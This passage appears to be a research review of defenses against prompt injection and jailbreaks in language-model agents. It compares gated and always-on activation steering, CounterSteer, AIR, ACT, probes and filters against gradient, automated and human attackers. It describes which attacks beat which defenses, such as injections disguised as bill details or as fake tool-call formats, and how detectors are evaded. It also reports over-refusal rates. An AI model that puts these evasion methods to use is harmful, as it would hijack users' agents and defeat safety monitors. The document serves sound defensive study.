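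Bosco and Srinivasan built a gate that checks each prompt once with a linear probe. If the probe classifies the prompt as harmful, the gate adds a refusal direction to the model's activations throughout the reply. They tested the gate on Mistral-7B with 100 harmful requests, first using a gradient attack designed for the undefended model and then one that accounted for the steering. Two automated judges decided which replies were harmful.

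| Attack and defense | Success, main judge | Success, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no defense | 41% | 16% |
| Ordinary attack, gated steering | 18% | 5% |
| Steering-aware attack, no defense | 42% | 16% |
| Steering-aware attack, gated steering | 44% | 12% |

By the main judge's figures, the adaptive attack eliminated the gate's benefit. Bosco and Srinivasan call the 44 percent figure an artifact because this judge can misclassify a refusal as compliance if the reply starts agreeably. That explanation is a little awkward because they had defended the 18 percent figure by arguing that the judge did not make this error. They trust the second judge more because it evaluates the whole reply.

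The second judge's figures also show that the gate kept little of its protection against the adaptive attack. With 100 requests, a measured success rate of 12 percent is compatible with a true rate from 7 to 20 percent, a range that includes the undefended 16 percent. In a repeat of the experiment covering 300 requests, the ordinary attack succeeded 17.7 percent of the time with no defense and 3.7 percent of the time against the gate, while the adaptive attack succeeded against the gate 15.3 percent of the time.

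Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the weakness to the detector, not the steering. Their best evidence is a version that steered on every prompt without consulting the detector. According to the second judge, the adaptive attack succeeded against this version only 5 percent of the time, or 2.3 percent over the 300 requests, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the steering and had optimized against this version. The attack also lowered the detector's scores, apparently as a side effect, so the version gated by the detector steered at fewer layers.

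Removing the gate is impractical here because the model then refuses too much. The always-on version, which pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt, refused 69 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 11 percent for the undefended model. An injection defense can avoid some of this over-refusal by editing only the untrusted text, as CounterSteer does, so that the user's own request reaches the model unchanged.

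The steering also had weaknesses. Against simple roleplay jailbreaks from a fixed list, the detector fired on every harmful prompt, yet steering raised the attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 63.5 to 78 percent. Steering helped only a little against requests framed as fiction, where the rate fell from 96.5 to 81.5 percent. Neither case involved evasion. The always-on edit survived one well-informed gradient attack, but this doesn't show that the edit is robust and only the detector is weak.

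The gate did withstand an attack on Falcon-Mamba that was designed around the steering. The detector fired on all 100 prompts, and the defense cut the attack's success rate from 15 to 1 percent. But this was not a demanding test, because the attack rarely worked even on the undefended model. Bosco and Srinivasan also measured success on replies of 64 tokens, or a few sentences. When they let the model write 256 tokens, the success rate of one static attack against the gate rose from 5 to 17.5 percent, and only about a tenth of the replies were coherent.

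They also compared the gate with a much simpler defense that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. The two performed about equally well, so steering added no protection against jailbreaks beyond what the detector gave. Steering is more useful in an injection defense, because if an assistant refused to summarize a user's mail whenever one message contained an injection, any sender could disable it.

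### Giving the attacker CounterSteer's vector

CounterSteer edits the model's activations with a steering vector and has no detector to evade. Russinovich assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights, the method, which layers it edits and how strongly. In the strongest test, the attacker also had the exact steering vector and could compute gradients through the defended model.

On gpt-oss-20b, this attack compromised 2 of 52 episodes (3.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 13 percent). In another episode, the plain injection worked against CounterSteer but the optimized version did not, so an attacker who tried both would have succeeded in 3 of the 52.

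In another test, the attacker rebuilt the vector from the published recipe. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the original, because the released code selects the same training samples each time. None of the 12 attacks optimized with it succeeded against CounterSteer, whereas 5 of the same 12 texts worked on the undefended model. All 12 also failed against the attacker's own rebuilt copy, even though the attacker had all of its gradients. Because the two vectors are so similar, this test is a smaller version of the one in which the attacker had the exact vector, and 0 successes in 12 attacks is compatible with a true success rate as high as 24 percent.

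These results are impressive if the optimizer was strong, but there is little evidence that it was. The table compares optimized text with the plain injections it started from, both for attacks that make the agent take a new action and for attacks that only change an argument of a legitimate tool call.

| Attack on gpt-oss-20b | Plain injection, no defense | Optimized text, no defense | Optimized text, CounterSteer |
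|---|---|---|---|
| New action | 26 of 52 | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Changed argument, original method | 38 of 52 | 28 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Changed argument, revised method | 34 of 52 | 29 of 52 | 1 of 52 |

On the undefended model, optimization made the injections slightly less effective every time. But the optimizer was working against the steered model, so its text did not have to suit the undefended one. One of its two successful injections in the first row worked only when the defense was on, which suggests that the optimizer found something specific to the steered model. Still, a convincing test would also show the optimizer clearly outperforming plain injections somewhere, and Russinovich himself says that the undefended comparison is not evidence of a strong attack.

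The results for changed arguments are even weaker. The original method succeeded only once, in a case where the plain injection had also succeeded. The revised method's only recorded success was a scoring error in which the model quoted the injection without obeying it. Russinovich does not treat either result as evidence of robustness. The original method pushed the model to act at once, whereas the model reasoned first in all 306 real compromises of this kind that he examined. The revised method allowed for this reasoning, but its search mostly stalled before finding a good attack.

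An attacker who could see only the model's outputs did much better on changed arguments, breaking most of the samples. Athalye and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests of an image defense and took it as a sign that the white-box attack was flawed.

The runs on Qwen3-30B were also inconclusive. No attack reached its goal, but with only 16 separate samples, the true success rate could still be as high as about 21 percent. Without a defense, plain injections succeeded on 10 of the 16, and optimization added one more. About two thirds of the searches were still improving when Russinovich stopped them. Like the first attack on changed arguments, these searches pushed the model to act immediately, which it never did when it was actually compromised. Gradient attacks seem poorly suited to models that write out long reasoning before they act, so their failure on such models is weaker evidence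 that the defense works.

### How much room an always-on edit has

An always-on edit makes no decision that an attacker could flip, but its strength is fixed, so an injection may still work if the edit is too weak to suppress it. Russinovich tested whether an attacker could exploit this fixed strength through the step that restores each activation to its original length.

Subtracting 2 from the first number of the activation (3, 4) gives (1, 4), which turns the activation by about 23 degrees. If the activation were 25 percent longer, at (3.75, 5), the same subtraction would give (1.75, 5) and turn it by only about 18 degrees. The defense therefore has a weaker effect on longer activations.

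When Russinovich weakened the defense as much as 25 percent longer activations would, attacks that changed an argument succeeded 59.6 percent of the time instead of 9.6 percent. With the strength set far too low, they succeeded 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 80.8 percent with no defense. However, attack text did not seem able to weaken the defense this way. Of the 14 kinds tested, the best lengthened the injected instruction's activations by only 0.6 percent, and none made attacks on the defended model more successful.

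This is more informative than the gradient attacks because Russinovich measured both what an attacker would need and how close real text came to it, but it covers only one weakness. He says he did not test the more direct attack of searching for wording that carries little of the steering direction to begin with. Against an always-on defense, that would be the equivalent of lowering a probe's score, the kind of attack that defeated TaskTracker.

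### Marking untrusted text at every layer

AIR, which trains a model with a privilege mark added to every token at every layer, has faced a gradient attack that clearly worked on undefended models. Kariyappa and Suh ran it on 208 tasks per model. Without a defense it succeeded 77.5 percent of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, and 99.5 percent on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the static attacks in the same study, it was strong enough to tell the defenses apart:

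| Model and training | Delimiters at the input | Vector added at the input | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, preferences | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferences | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferences | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |

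Attacks succeeded least often against AIR in all six comparisons. The models in each row had the same training and differed only in how they marked untrusted text, so the result is good evidence that repeating the mark at every layer helps. The gain was small where a mark at the input already worked well, as with the preference-trained Llama-3.1-8B.

Models trained on preferences between good and bad answers mostly resisted the attack better than models trained to imitate correct answers. The true gap may be larger than measured, because Kariyappa and Suh ran the attack four times as long against the preference-trained models. The attack became more effective the longer it ran, so its measured success against the imitation-trained models is probably too low.

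Every attack was meant to make the model write the same short phrase in a single reply, and Kariyappa and Suh measured success using the probability the model gave to that phrase. They did not test attacks that get an agent to misuse a tool over several turns. They also note that AIR has no formal guarantee, so particular inputs or better attacks might still succeed.

In the same table, the gradient attack succeeded 13 to 32 percent of the time against preference training with delimiters, which is essentially SecAlign's method. Nasr and colleagues searched over the attack's wording instead and succeeded 96 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a close relative of SecAlign. The models and tasks were different, but the large gap suggests that AIR's low rates would also rise under such an attack, which Kariyappa and Suh did not try.

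## Tests with automated attackers that see only outputs

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still submit an injection, see whether it worked, reword it and try again. This search needs far less access than a gradient attack, and because it works on whole phrases, it avoids the difficulty that stalled many of the gradient attacks on CounterSteer. On two models, CounterSteer cut one such attacker's success rate by about three quarters. But that attacker had only six rounds, and a simpler search through different wordings still got the agent to use altered arguments in most samples.

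### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that generates new injections for each agent and defense under test. The attacker controls a piece of text that the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review. In each round, a language model reviews the earlier attempts and their success rates, suggests why the weaker ones failed, and writes a new version. AutoDojo runs the defended agent on the new text, and the underlying benchmark (AgentDojo or AgentDyn) checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. The search starts from existing injections, called seeds, and normally lasts six rounds.

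The attacker doesn't know which defense the agent has and cannot see the agent's reasoning. Several user requests lead the agent to the same injected text, and the attacker learns only how many of them led to a successful attack. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic, because someone trying to divert payments can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that fail.

They tested ten defenses, none of which reads or changes activations. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

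| Defense | What it does | Clean tasks completed | Static attack success | AutoDojo success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Adds a warning to each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results with delimiters | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
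| Protect AI Detector | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a plan based on the user's request | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and checks where each argument came from | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
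| ROPE | Blocks calls whose sensitive values come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo succeeded in 28 percent of cases. The filter also kept the agent from completing about a third of its clean tasks. PromptGuard let the agent complete nearly all its clean tasks but stopped very few attacks.

AutoDojo scored lower than the static attack against several defenses because Ma and colleagues report results only for newly written injections, even when a seed worked better. A real attacker would use whichever injection worked best, so the higher of the two figures in each row is closer to the actual risk.

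The defenses that restrict what the agent can do resisted the attacks best. CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, and rewording the injection does not change that. CaMeL blocked every attack in these tests, but with it the agent completed only 26.3 percent of its clean tasks. ROPE reduced task completion much less, though several of its developers also worked on AutoDojo.

The choice of model can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of defense. With no defense, AutoDojo succeeded in only 8.7 percent of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. A low success rate on such models is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

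Attacks also succeeded more often when users left more decisions to the text the agent was reading. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases where the user specified the action and all its details. The rate was 31.1 percent where the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill, and 54.2 percent where the user told the agent to do whatever the text said. The 54.2 percent figure comes from only 24 cases and four user requests. On AgentDyn, which has 114 such cases, only two of the three task suites showed a similar pattern.

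Ma and colleagues describe one injection that got past PIGuard by looking like ordinary details of a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. No sentence in it read as an instruction. A defense that is built to detect instructions in the model's activations would presumably have trouble catching it too.

### CounterSteer and its rivals against the same attacker

Russinovich ran AutoDojo's attacker against CounterSteer and nine other defenses. He averaged the results over 36 combinations of task suite, attack goal and place in the text, and counted the best result from either the seeds or the rewrites, so his figures are not comparable with those in the previous table. The clean-task columns come from separate AgentDojo runs and show performance relative to the undefended model.

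| Defense | gpt-oss-20b: attack success | gpt-oss-20b: clean-task performance kept | Qwen3-30B: attack success | Qwen3-30B: clean-task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | | 73.0% | |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 90.6% | 18.8% | 94.1% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 78.0% | 41.1% | 100% |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 88.7% | 55.8% | Not tested |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | 90.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
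| PIGuard | 16.6% | 58.2% | 36.0% | 62.7% |
| Protect AI Detector | 14.6% | 47.2% | Not tested | 54.9% |
| PromptGuard | 52.7% | 100% | 67.0% | 100% |
| Reminder | 47.3% | 88.7% | Not tested | 96.1% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 48.9% | 88.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 58.5% | 92.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Five defenses finished between 14.3 and 17.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b, which is too close to rank them on 36 combinations. Their losses in clean-task performance differ much more. CounterSteer and SecAlign each lost roughly 10 percent, AGRI lost 22 percent, PIGuard lost 42 percent and the Protect AI Detector lost 53 percent. The last two are filters, and some of their loss may come from Russinovich's setup, which replaces a whole message when the classifier flags something in it. Ma and colleagues delete only the flagged sentences.

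Without fine-tuning, CounterSteer did about as well as SecAlign, which changes the model's weights. Russinovich did the SecAlign fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b himself for this test. The defenses that only change the prompt did much worse, with attacks succeeding at least 47 percent of the time.

On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer clearly outperformed the other defenses tested. AGRI reduced static compromises by 79 percent on this model, but AutoDojo's successes by only 44 percent. Russinovich found that the probe often fired and AGRI inserted its warning, but the model still followed the injection. CounterSteer doesn't depend on the model heeding a warning, which may be why its results on the two models were so similar.

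CounterSteer helped much less on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered attack success from 37.7 to 30.7 percent. CachePrune lowered it to 25.2 percent. Russinovich considers the undefended rate on this model too low to distinguish between the defenses, but 37.7 percent still left room for a larger reduction than CounterSteer achieved.

Banking tasks were the hardest to protect on gpt-oss-20b. The attacker succeeded 45.8 percent of the time against CounterSteer, compared with 85.0 percent against the undefended model. SecAlign and PIGuard did about as badly. The successful injection was disguised as an item on a bill, much like the one that got past PIGuard in Ma and colleagues' test. CounterSteer weakens the model's tendency to treat untrusted text as instructions, so it does little when the false information looks like data the agent needs.

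The four seeds alone reached a 14.7 percent success rate against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, and six rounds of rewriting added 2.8 percentage points. Rewriting added about 7 points against each of the two strongest competing defenses. Russinovich concludes that CounterSteer's remaining weakness is to injections that resemble data rather than to optimized text.

The small gain could also mean that the search was too short. Rewriting added the same 2.8 points against PromptGuard, raising attack success from 49.9 to 52.7 percent, and PromptGuard is clearly not a strong defense. The small gain is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

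### Trying 24 wordings

Russinovich also attacked gpt-oss-20b with a fixed set of 24 wordings on each of 18 samples and counted a sample as cracked if any wording worked. The attacker never revises a wording, so the test is less adaptive than AutoDojo, though it allows more attempts per sample.

When the goal was to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing, 3 of the 18 samples cracked under CounterSteer. Only about 3 of the 432 attempts succeeded. When the goal was to change an argument in a call the user wanted, 13 samples cracked:

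| Defense | Samples cracked, altered arguments | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success of a single attempt, but this is little help against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 30.3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 24 would work is

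1 − (1 − 0.303)²⁴ ≈ 0.9998

At that rate, attacks should have succeeded on all 18 samples, but no wording worked on five of them. On the other 13, about 42 percent of attempts succeeded. CounterSteer therefore seems to protect some samples very well and others only partly.

Some of the most effective wordings were quite bland. Russinovich had fitted the steering vector to injections that claimed authority. He thinks the vector fails to stop altered arguments because the model chooses them later, while reasoning.

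SecAlign did far better than the other defenses here. Its one recorded failure seems to be a scoring error, since the model quoted the injection in an email but didn't obey it. It failed on none of the 18 samples where the attacker wanted a new tool call. However, Russinovich had trained SecAlign on the same families of wordings, so the test doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones. CounterSteer had a similar advantage, since he took the test wordings from the design he had used to fit its vector. Its 3 failures in 18 samples for new tool calls may well understate how often it would fail against an attacker who tries something different.

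CounterSteer does much better under a stricter count, where an attack succeeds only if the agent delivers the attacker's exact content. Just 1 of the 18 samples cracked for altered arguments. But only 3 cracked on the undefended model, so the number of cracked samples can't show much benefit. The success rate per attempt is more informative, and it fell from 7.6 to 0.2 percent. Which count matters depends on the attacker's goal. Diverting a payment requires the exact account number, whereas someone who wants to spoil a search may not care about the precise words.

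### ACT against a trained attacker

Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of each model. The attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models. On gpt-oss-20b, they succeeded 37.0 percent of the time against ACT and 57.4 percent against output-level training, which instead supervises the model's written replies.

This reversed the order from the static tests, where output-level training did better on all three benchmarks. The order may have reversed because output-level training taught the model to ignore familiar kinds of injection, while ACT changed something more general about the model's state as it begins its reply.

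ACT also did better on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. But neither method was very robust on Gemma-4-E4B. The difference between them there was clearer during the attackers' training than in their final success rates. On Phi-4-reasoning, output-level training was more robust, but performance on clean tasks was worse.

The trained attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models, so their training worked in general, but they may not have found the best attacks against ACT.

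Shah and colleagues tested whether the model would produce a fixed, harmless phrase in a single reply. They did not test getting an agent to make a correct tool call, which is probably harder. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, ACT held attack success near zero on three of the five models. It was also robust on Gemma-4-E4B in that experiment, so Shah and colleagues suspect that different training settings could improve its defense against injections.

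### What the search against the probes was looking for

Dong and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B under a search-based attack. According to their appendix, the goal of the search was to hijack the agent, not to evade the probes.

Dong and colleagues searched for successful attacks by having a language model rewrite injected tool results and running the agent on each rewrite. They kept the rewrites that the benchmark scored as successful attacks. On Qwen3-8B, 789 of 3,864 rewrites succeeded, and on Gemma-4-31B, 535 of 1,641 did. They then tested the probes on 500 successful runs for each model. They acknowledge that neither of their adaptive attacks optimized against the probe or AGRI.

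The search may even have selected for attacks that are easier for the probe to detect. A Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these attacks, compared with 0.975 on ordinary unseen attacks. This could happen if the features of a text that sway the agent also raise the probe's score, because the search keeps only successful attacks. As in their main tests, Dong and colleagues also picked the best layer afterwards, which slightly inflates the AUROC. And AUROC doesn't show how many attacks would score above 0.5, the threshold at which AGRI inserts its warning.

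At least for these two models, the result does ease the concern that successful injections are harder for probes to detect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* found that methods trained to detect injections often responded more strongly to failed attacks than to successful ones. Here every attack had succeeded, and the probes still ranked the injected turns above the clean ones with almost no errors.

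The second adaptive attack added a sentence asking the model not to internally represent its awareness of the injection. Under this attack, the AUROC was 1.000 on Qwen3-8B and 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B. This is a weak test because a model probably couldn't hide such a signal on request.

Russinovich's AutoDojo run against AGRI came closer to testing a probe. A rewrite that evaded the probe and hijacked the agent would have counted as a success, so the search could have discovered evasion without seeing the probe's score. Instead, it often found injections that the model obeyed despite the warning. This suggests that the warning was easier to get past than the probe, but where the warning failed, the attacker had no reason to look for a way around the probe.

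Ma and colleagues gave their attacker a detector's score and the reason each attempt had failed, but the detector was PIGuard, which reads text rather than activations. The attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. They explain that the rewriting model focused on getting past the filter and produced injections that influenced the agent less.

This supports the idea that evading a detector can weaken an attack. But the drop is only about 18 of 389 cases, and Ma and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure random variation. The drop may also reflect how this language model used the extra information. Jia and colleagues found no such tradeoff when they used an optimizer against Attention Tracker.

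### What six rounds can establish

AutoDojo's attacker has only six rounds, but it succeeded 52.4 percent of the time on undefended GPT-4o-mini. The best of four earlier automated attacks succeeded 23.1 percent of the time with the same number of runs of the target agent. Two of those attacks use reinforcement learning and improved when Ma and colleagues gave them the full published amount of training, but AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defenses. Replacing its rewriting model with either of two others lowered success against PIGuard only slightly, from 28.0 percent to 26.2 or 24.9 percent.

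AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard rose slowly with more rounds, from 26.0 percent after two to 28.0 after six and 30.8 after twelve. Success on the banking and messaging tasks had stopped rising by the sixth round, while most of the gains on the travel tasks came between the sixth and the twelfth. Telling the attacker which user requests had succeeded, and not just how many, also raised success on the travel tasks from 8.6 to 15.7 percent.

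Stronger attackers have done much better against some of the same defenses. Nasr and colleagues reached 71 percent attack success against PIGuard and above 95 percent against Spotlighting, compared with AutoDojo's 28.0 and 46.8 percent on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues used different models and tasks, and their attackers had more information and larger budgets. CounterSteer's 17.5 percent is therefore best read as a minimum for what a patient attacker could achieve. Russinovich says he has not tested longer AutoDojo searches.

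A short search can still support some comparisons. If a weak attacker breaks a defense, a stronger one will too, so the failures of PromptGuard and the prompt-based defenses are well established. The near-tie between CounterSteer, AGRI and SecAlign on gpt-oss-20b is much less certain, because a longer search might find a weakness in one but not the others.

The results are also uncertain because Russinovich developed CounterSteer and built the versions of AGRI, CachePrune and SecAlign that he compared it with. The original developers of those three defenses might have got better results from them. Russinovich did report results that count against CounterSteer, including AGRI's lower attack success on gpt-oss-20b and the 13 cracked samples. He also set the plan for the AutoDojo comparison before running it.

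One of Russinovich's experiments shows that results on development data can mislead. A modified version of CounterSteer beat the original in every comparison on the samples he used for development. In the wording search, attacks achieved at least one of their two goals on 11 of the 18 samples, compared with 15 for the original. But the modified version did worse on new samples. In one test of altered arguments, attacks succeeded against it on 4 of 24 samples (16.7 percent), compared with 1 of 24 (4.2 percent) for the original, and he rejected the new version. The figures from the wording search all come from development samples, so they could mislead in the same way.

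Of the activation-based defenses in these tests, only AGRI and CachePrune were attacked by someone other than their developers, and both did much worse than CounterSteer on Qwen3-30B. The gap may reflect real weaknesses in the two defenses, flaws in Russinovich's rebuilt versions of them, or the greater care he took with his own defense, CounterSteer. He has released CounterSteer's code and steering vectors, along with his versions of the other defenses, so others can now test these explanations.

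## Human attackers: a public competition and a replay of its attacks

In a public competition, hundreds of people attacked TaskTracker, a detector that compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text, and many of them beat it. No comparable contest seems to have tested activation steering. The closest evidence comes from Russinovich, who replayed the competition's successful emails against CounterSteer, a steering defense. None of the emails worked, but the attackers hadn't written them to beat CounterSteer.

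### Forty levels

LLMail-Inject, the email competition, ran its first phase from December 2024 to February 2025 and its second in March and April 2025. The first phase drew 621 people. Abdelnabi and colleagues count 292 teams, while Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* gives 224.

There were four scenarios. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the assistant always read the attacker's email. In the third, the user asked about a project, so the attacker's email had to rank among the top ten search results for the assistant to read it. In the fourth, the attacker also had to get the assistant to pass on information from another email.

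The competition had 40 levels, one for each combination of four scenarios, two assistants, and five defenses. The assistants were Phi-3 (an open model) and GPT-4o-mini (a closed one). The defenses were TaskTracker, spotlighting, a text classifier from Microsoft, a language model acting as a judge, and all four together.

Participants knew which defense they faced and how it worked. After each submission, they saw whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the mail tool with the right recipient and content. They could not see what the assistant wrote. The winner, a one-person team that solved 36 levels, said a real attacker would test on their own account first and could read the assistant's replies there.

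Phi-3's weights are public, so teams could in principle have used gradients to attack TaskTracker. Attacks of that kind later evaded its probes almost every time. None of the five leading teams that described their methods mentioned gradients, and they mostly tried different wordings until something worked. The competition therefore measures what people can do with text and a pass/fail signal.

### TaskTracker against the other defenses

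The table gives the share of teams that beat each defense in the fourth scenario with GPT-4o-mini, out of those that tried. The last column gives the average number of failed submissions before a team's first success across all four scenarios.

| Defense | Teams that beat it | Failed attempts before success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
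| Model as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not reported |

The averages leave out teams that gave up, so they understate the effort needed, probably most for the judge. The ranking of the three detectors stayed similar when Abdelnabi and colleagues looked only at teams that had solved many levels. TaskTracker's lead over spotlighting is small enough that it may be due to chance.

TaskTracker's lead over the text classifier may partly reflect where the organizers set the thresholds. When they later ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, TaskTracker falsely flagged 4.0 percent and the text classifier flagged none. The organizers could therefore have lowered the text classifier's threshold, and it would then have caught more attacks. Some of TaskTracker's developers helped organize the competition, though the attackers were outsiders competing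 for money.

The judge was harder to beat than TaskTracker at a similar false positive rate (5.0 percent), but it costs much more to run. Two prize-winning teams reported that an email that got past the judge usually also got past TaskTracker and the text classifier, but that spotlighting needed a different approach. If that is typical, TaskTracker adds little protection to a system that already has a judge. The recall figures support this. The judge alone caught 99.4 percent of first-phase attacks, and adding a TaskTracker probe raised this to 99.6 or 99.7 percent, depending on the probe's model.

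### Success per submission and success per team

Only 0.8 percent of first-phase submissions succeeded, but a defense with that rate can still be beaten by 44 percent of teams, which sounds much less safe. If 100 teams each fail 159 times and then succeed, they make 16,000 submissions with 100 successes. The success rate is then about 0.6 percent per submission and 100 percent per team.

The success rate per submission also depends on how competitors behave. Some submissions only probed the defenses. An automated annotator found no injection in 9,452 of the distinct first-phase emails and was unsure about another 23,911. Success rates jump once a team finds an attack that works. One prize-winning team said that about one in 10 to 15 variants of a working email succeeded.

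The number of attempts varied widely. For TaskTracker, the mean was 159 and the standard deviation was 518. If every team had the same fixed chance of success on every try, the two would be about equal. A few teams must have needed thousands of attempts, and the typical successful team probably needed far fewer than 159.

Later competitions on undefended agents show the same gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5 percent of attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 8.5 percent, and participants broke it in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was little sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

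*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates near 100 percent across models and scenarios in an earlier contest. Abdelnabi and colleagues report about 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts for the same contest, or roughly 3 percent, so the higher rate presumably allows attackers repeated attempts.

### The second phase

For the second phase, the organizers kept the two summary scenarios and strengthened the defenses. They ran TaskTracker on two newer models, Phi-3.5 MoE and Phi-4, as well as on Phi-3. They also updated the text classifier and the judge's prompt, told the assistant not to follow instructions in emails, and blocked paraphrases of attacks that had already worked. The leaderboard for the two-email scenario showed these numbers of solves:

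| Defense | Solves, Phi-3 assistant | Solves, GPT-4o-mini assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 23 | 6 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 19 | 5 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 16 | 4 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 13 | 3 |
| Model as judge | 6 | 3 |
| All combined | 3 | 0 |

So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much each change helped compared with the first phase. Comparisons within the table are fairer because the extra protections applied to every row. Newer models seem to make TaskTracker harder to beat, and one leading team ranked the three versions in the same order. But the leaderboard doesn't show how many teams tried each level, and the Phi-4 version also flagged slightly more of the Enron emails (5.7 percent).

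When TaskTracker defended GPT-4o-mini, it read the activations of a Phi model given the same emails. An attacker therefore had to write a single text that TaskTracker would judge clean from Phi's activations and that would still hijack GPT-4o-mini. A few teams succeeded.

No submission beat all the defenses combined on GPT-4o-mini. This was the competition's best result for a defense, but it comes from a five-week period with smaller prizes, and one of the leading teams joined with only six days left.

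After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on every distinct email that had made an assistant call the mail tool, including emails that a detector had caught at the time. The first phase produced 25,323 of these emails and the second produced 3,688. The table shows the share each detector flagged.

| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
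| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The second-phase attacks were harder for the text classifiers to detect and easier for TaskTracker. This may be because the blocklist pushed teams toward unusual wording, which evades text classifiers but may still clearly affect the activations.

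The 99.8 percent recall is weak evidence that TaskTracker withstands adaptive attackers. A team that can't get past TaskTracker keeps sending emails that hijack the assistant but get caught, and each of them raises the recall. The figure also fits poorly with the leaderboard, where 13 teams got past the same detector on the Phi-3 assistant in one scenario alone. Missing 0.2 percent of 3,688 attacks would mean only about seven misses. The replay probably used a different threshold or setup from the live competition.

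### Replaying the successful emails against CounterSteer

Russinovich collected the 2,018 distinct emails that had succeeded end to end and replayed each one in a copy of the competition's assistant, once for each scenario in which it had worked. This gave 2,052 runs.

| Model | Runs | Succeeded without defense | Succeeded with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,052 | 128 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,537 | 117 | 0 |

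With CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b covered the retrieved emails in clean mail as well as it did without the defense and sent no messages that the user hadn't asked for, so CounterSteer did not achieve this result by disabling the assistant. Russinovich fitted the steering vector without using any of the competition's emails.

The result is weaker than it would be if all 2,052 runs tested the defense, because 1,924 of them also failed on the undefended gpt-oss-20b. Only the other 128 could show whether CounterSteer helps, and none of them succeeded against it. That is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent for attacks like these, and the estimate doesn't extend to other kinds of attacks.

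Those attacks were also a narrow selection. Between 90 and 97 percent of the attacks that succeeded on the two models without a defense came from emails that imitated the format of a conversation or a tool call, so that the model treated the attacker's text as something the user or system had written. CounterSteer targets this confusion. Emails built mainly to disguise their contents from detectors succeeded only about 0.4 percent of the time on the new models, so the replay hardly tested this kind of attack.

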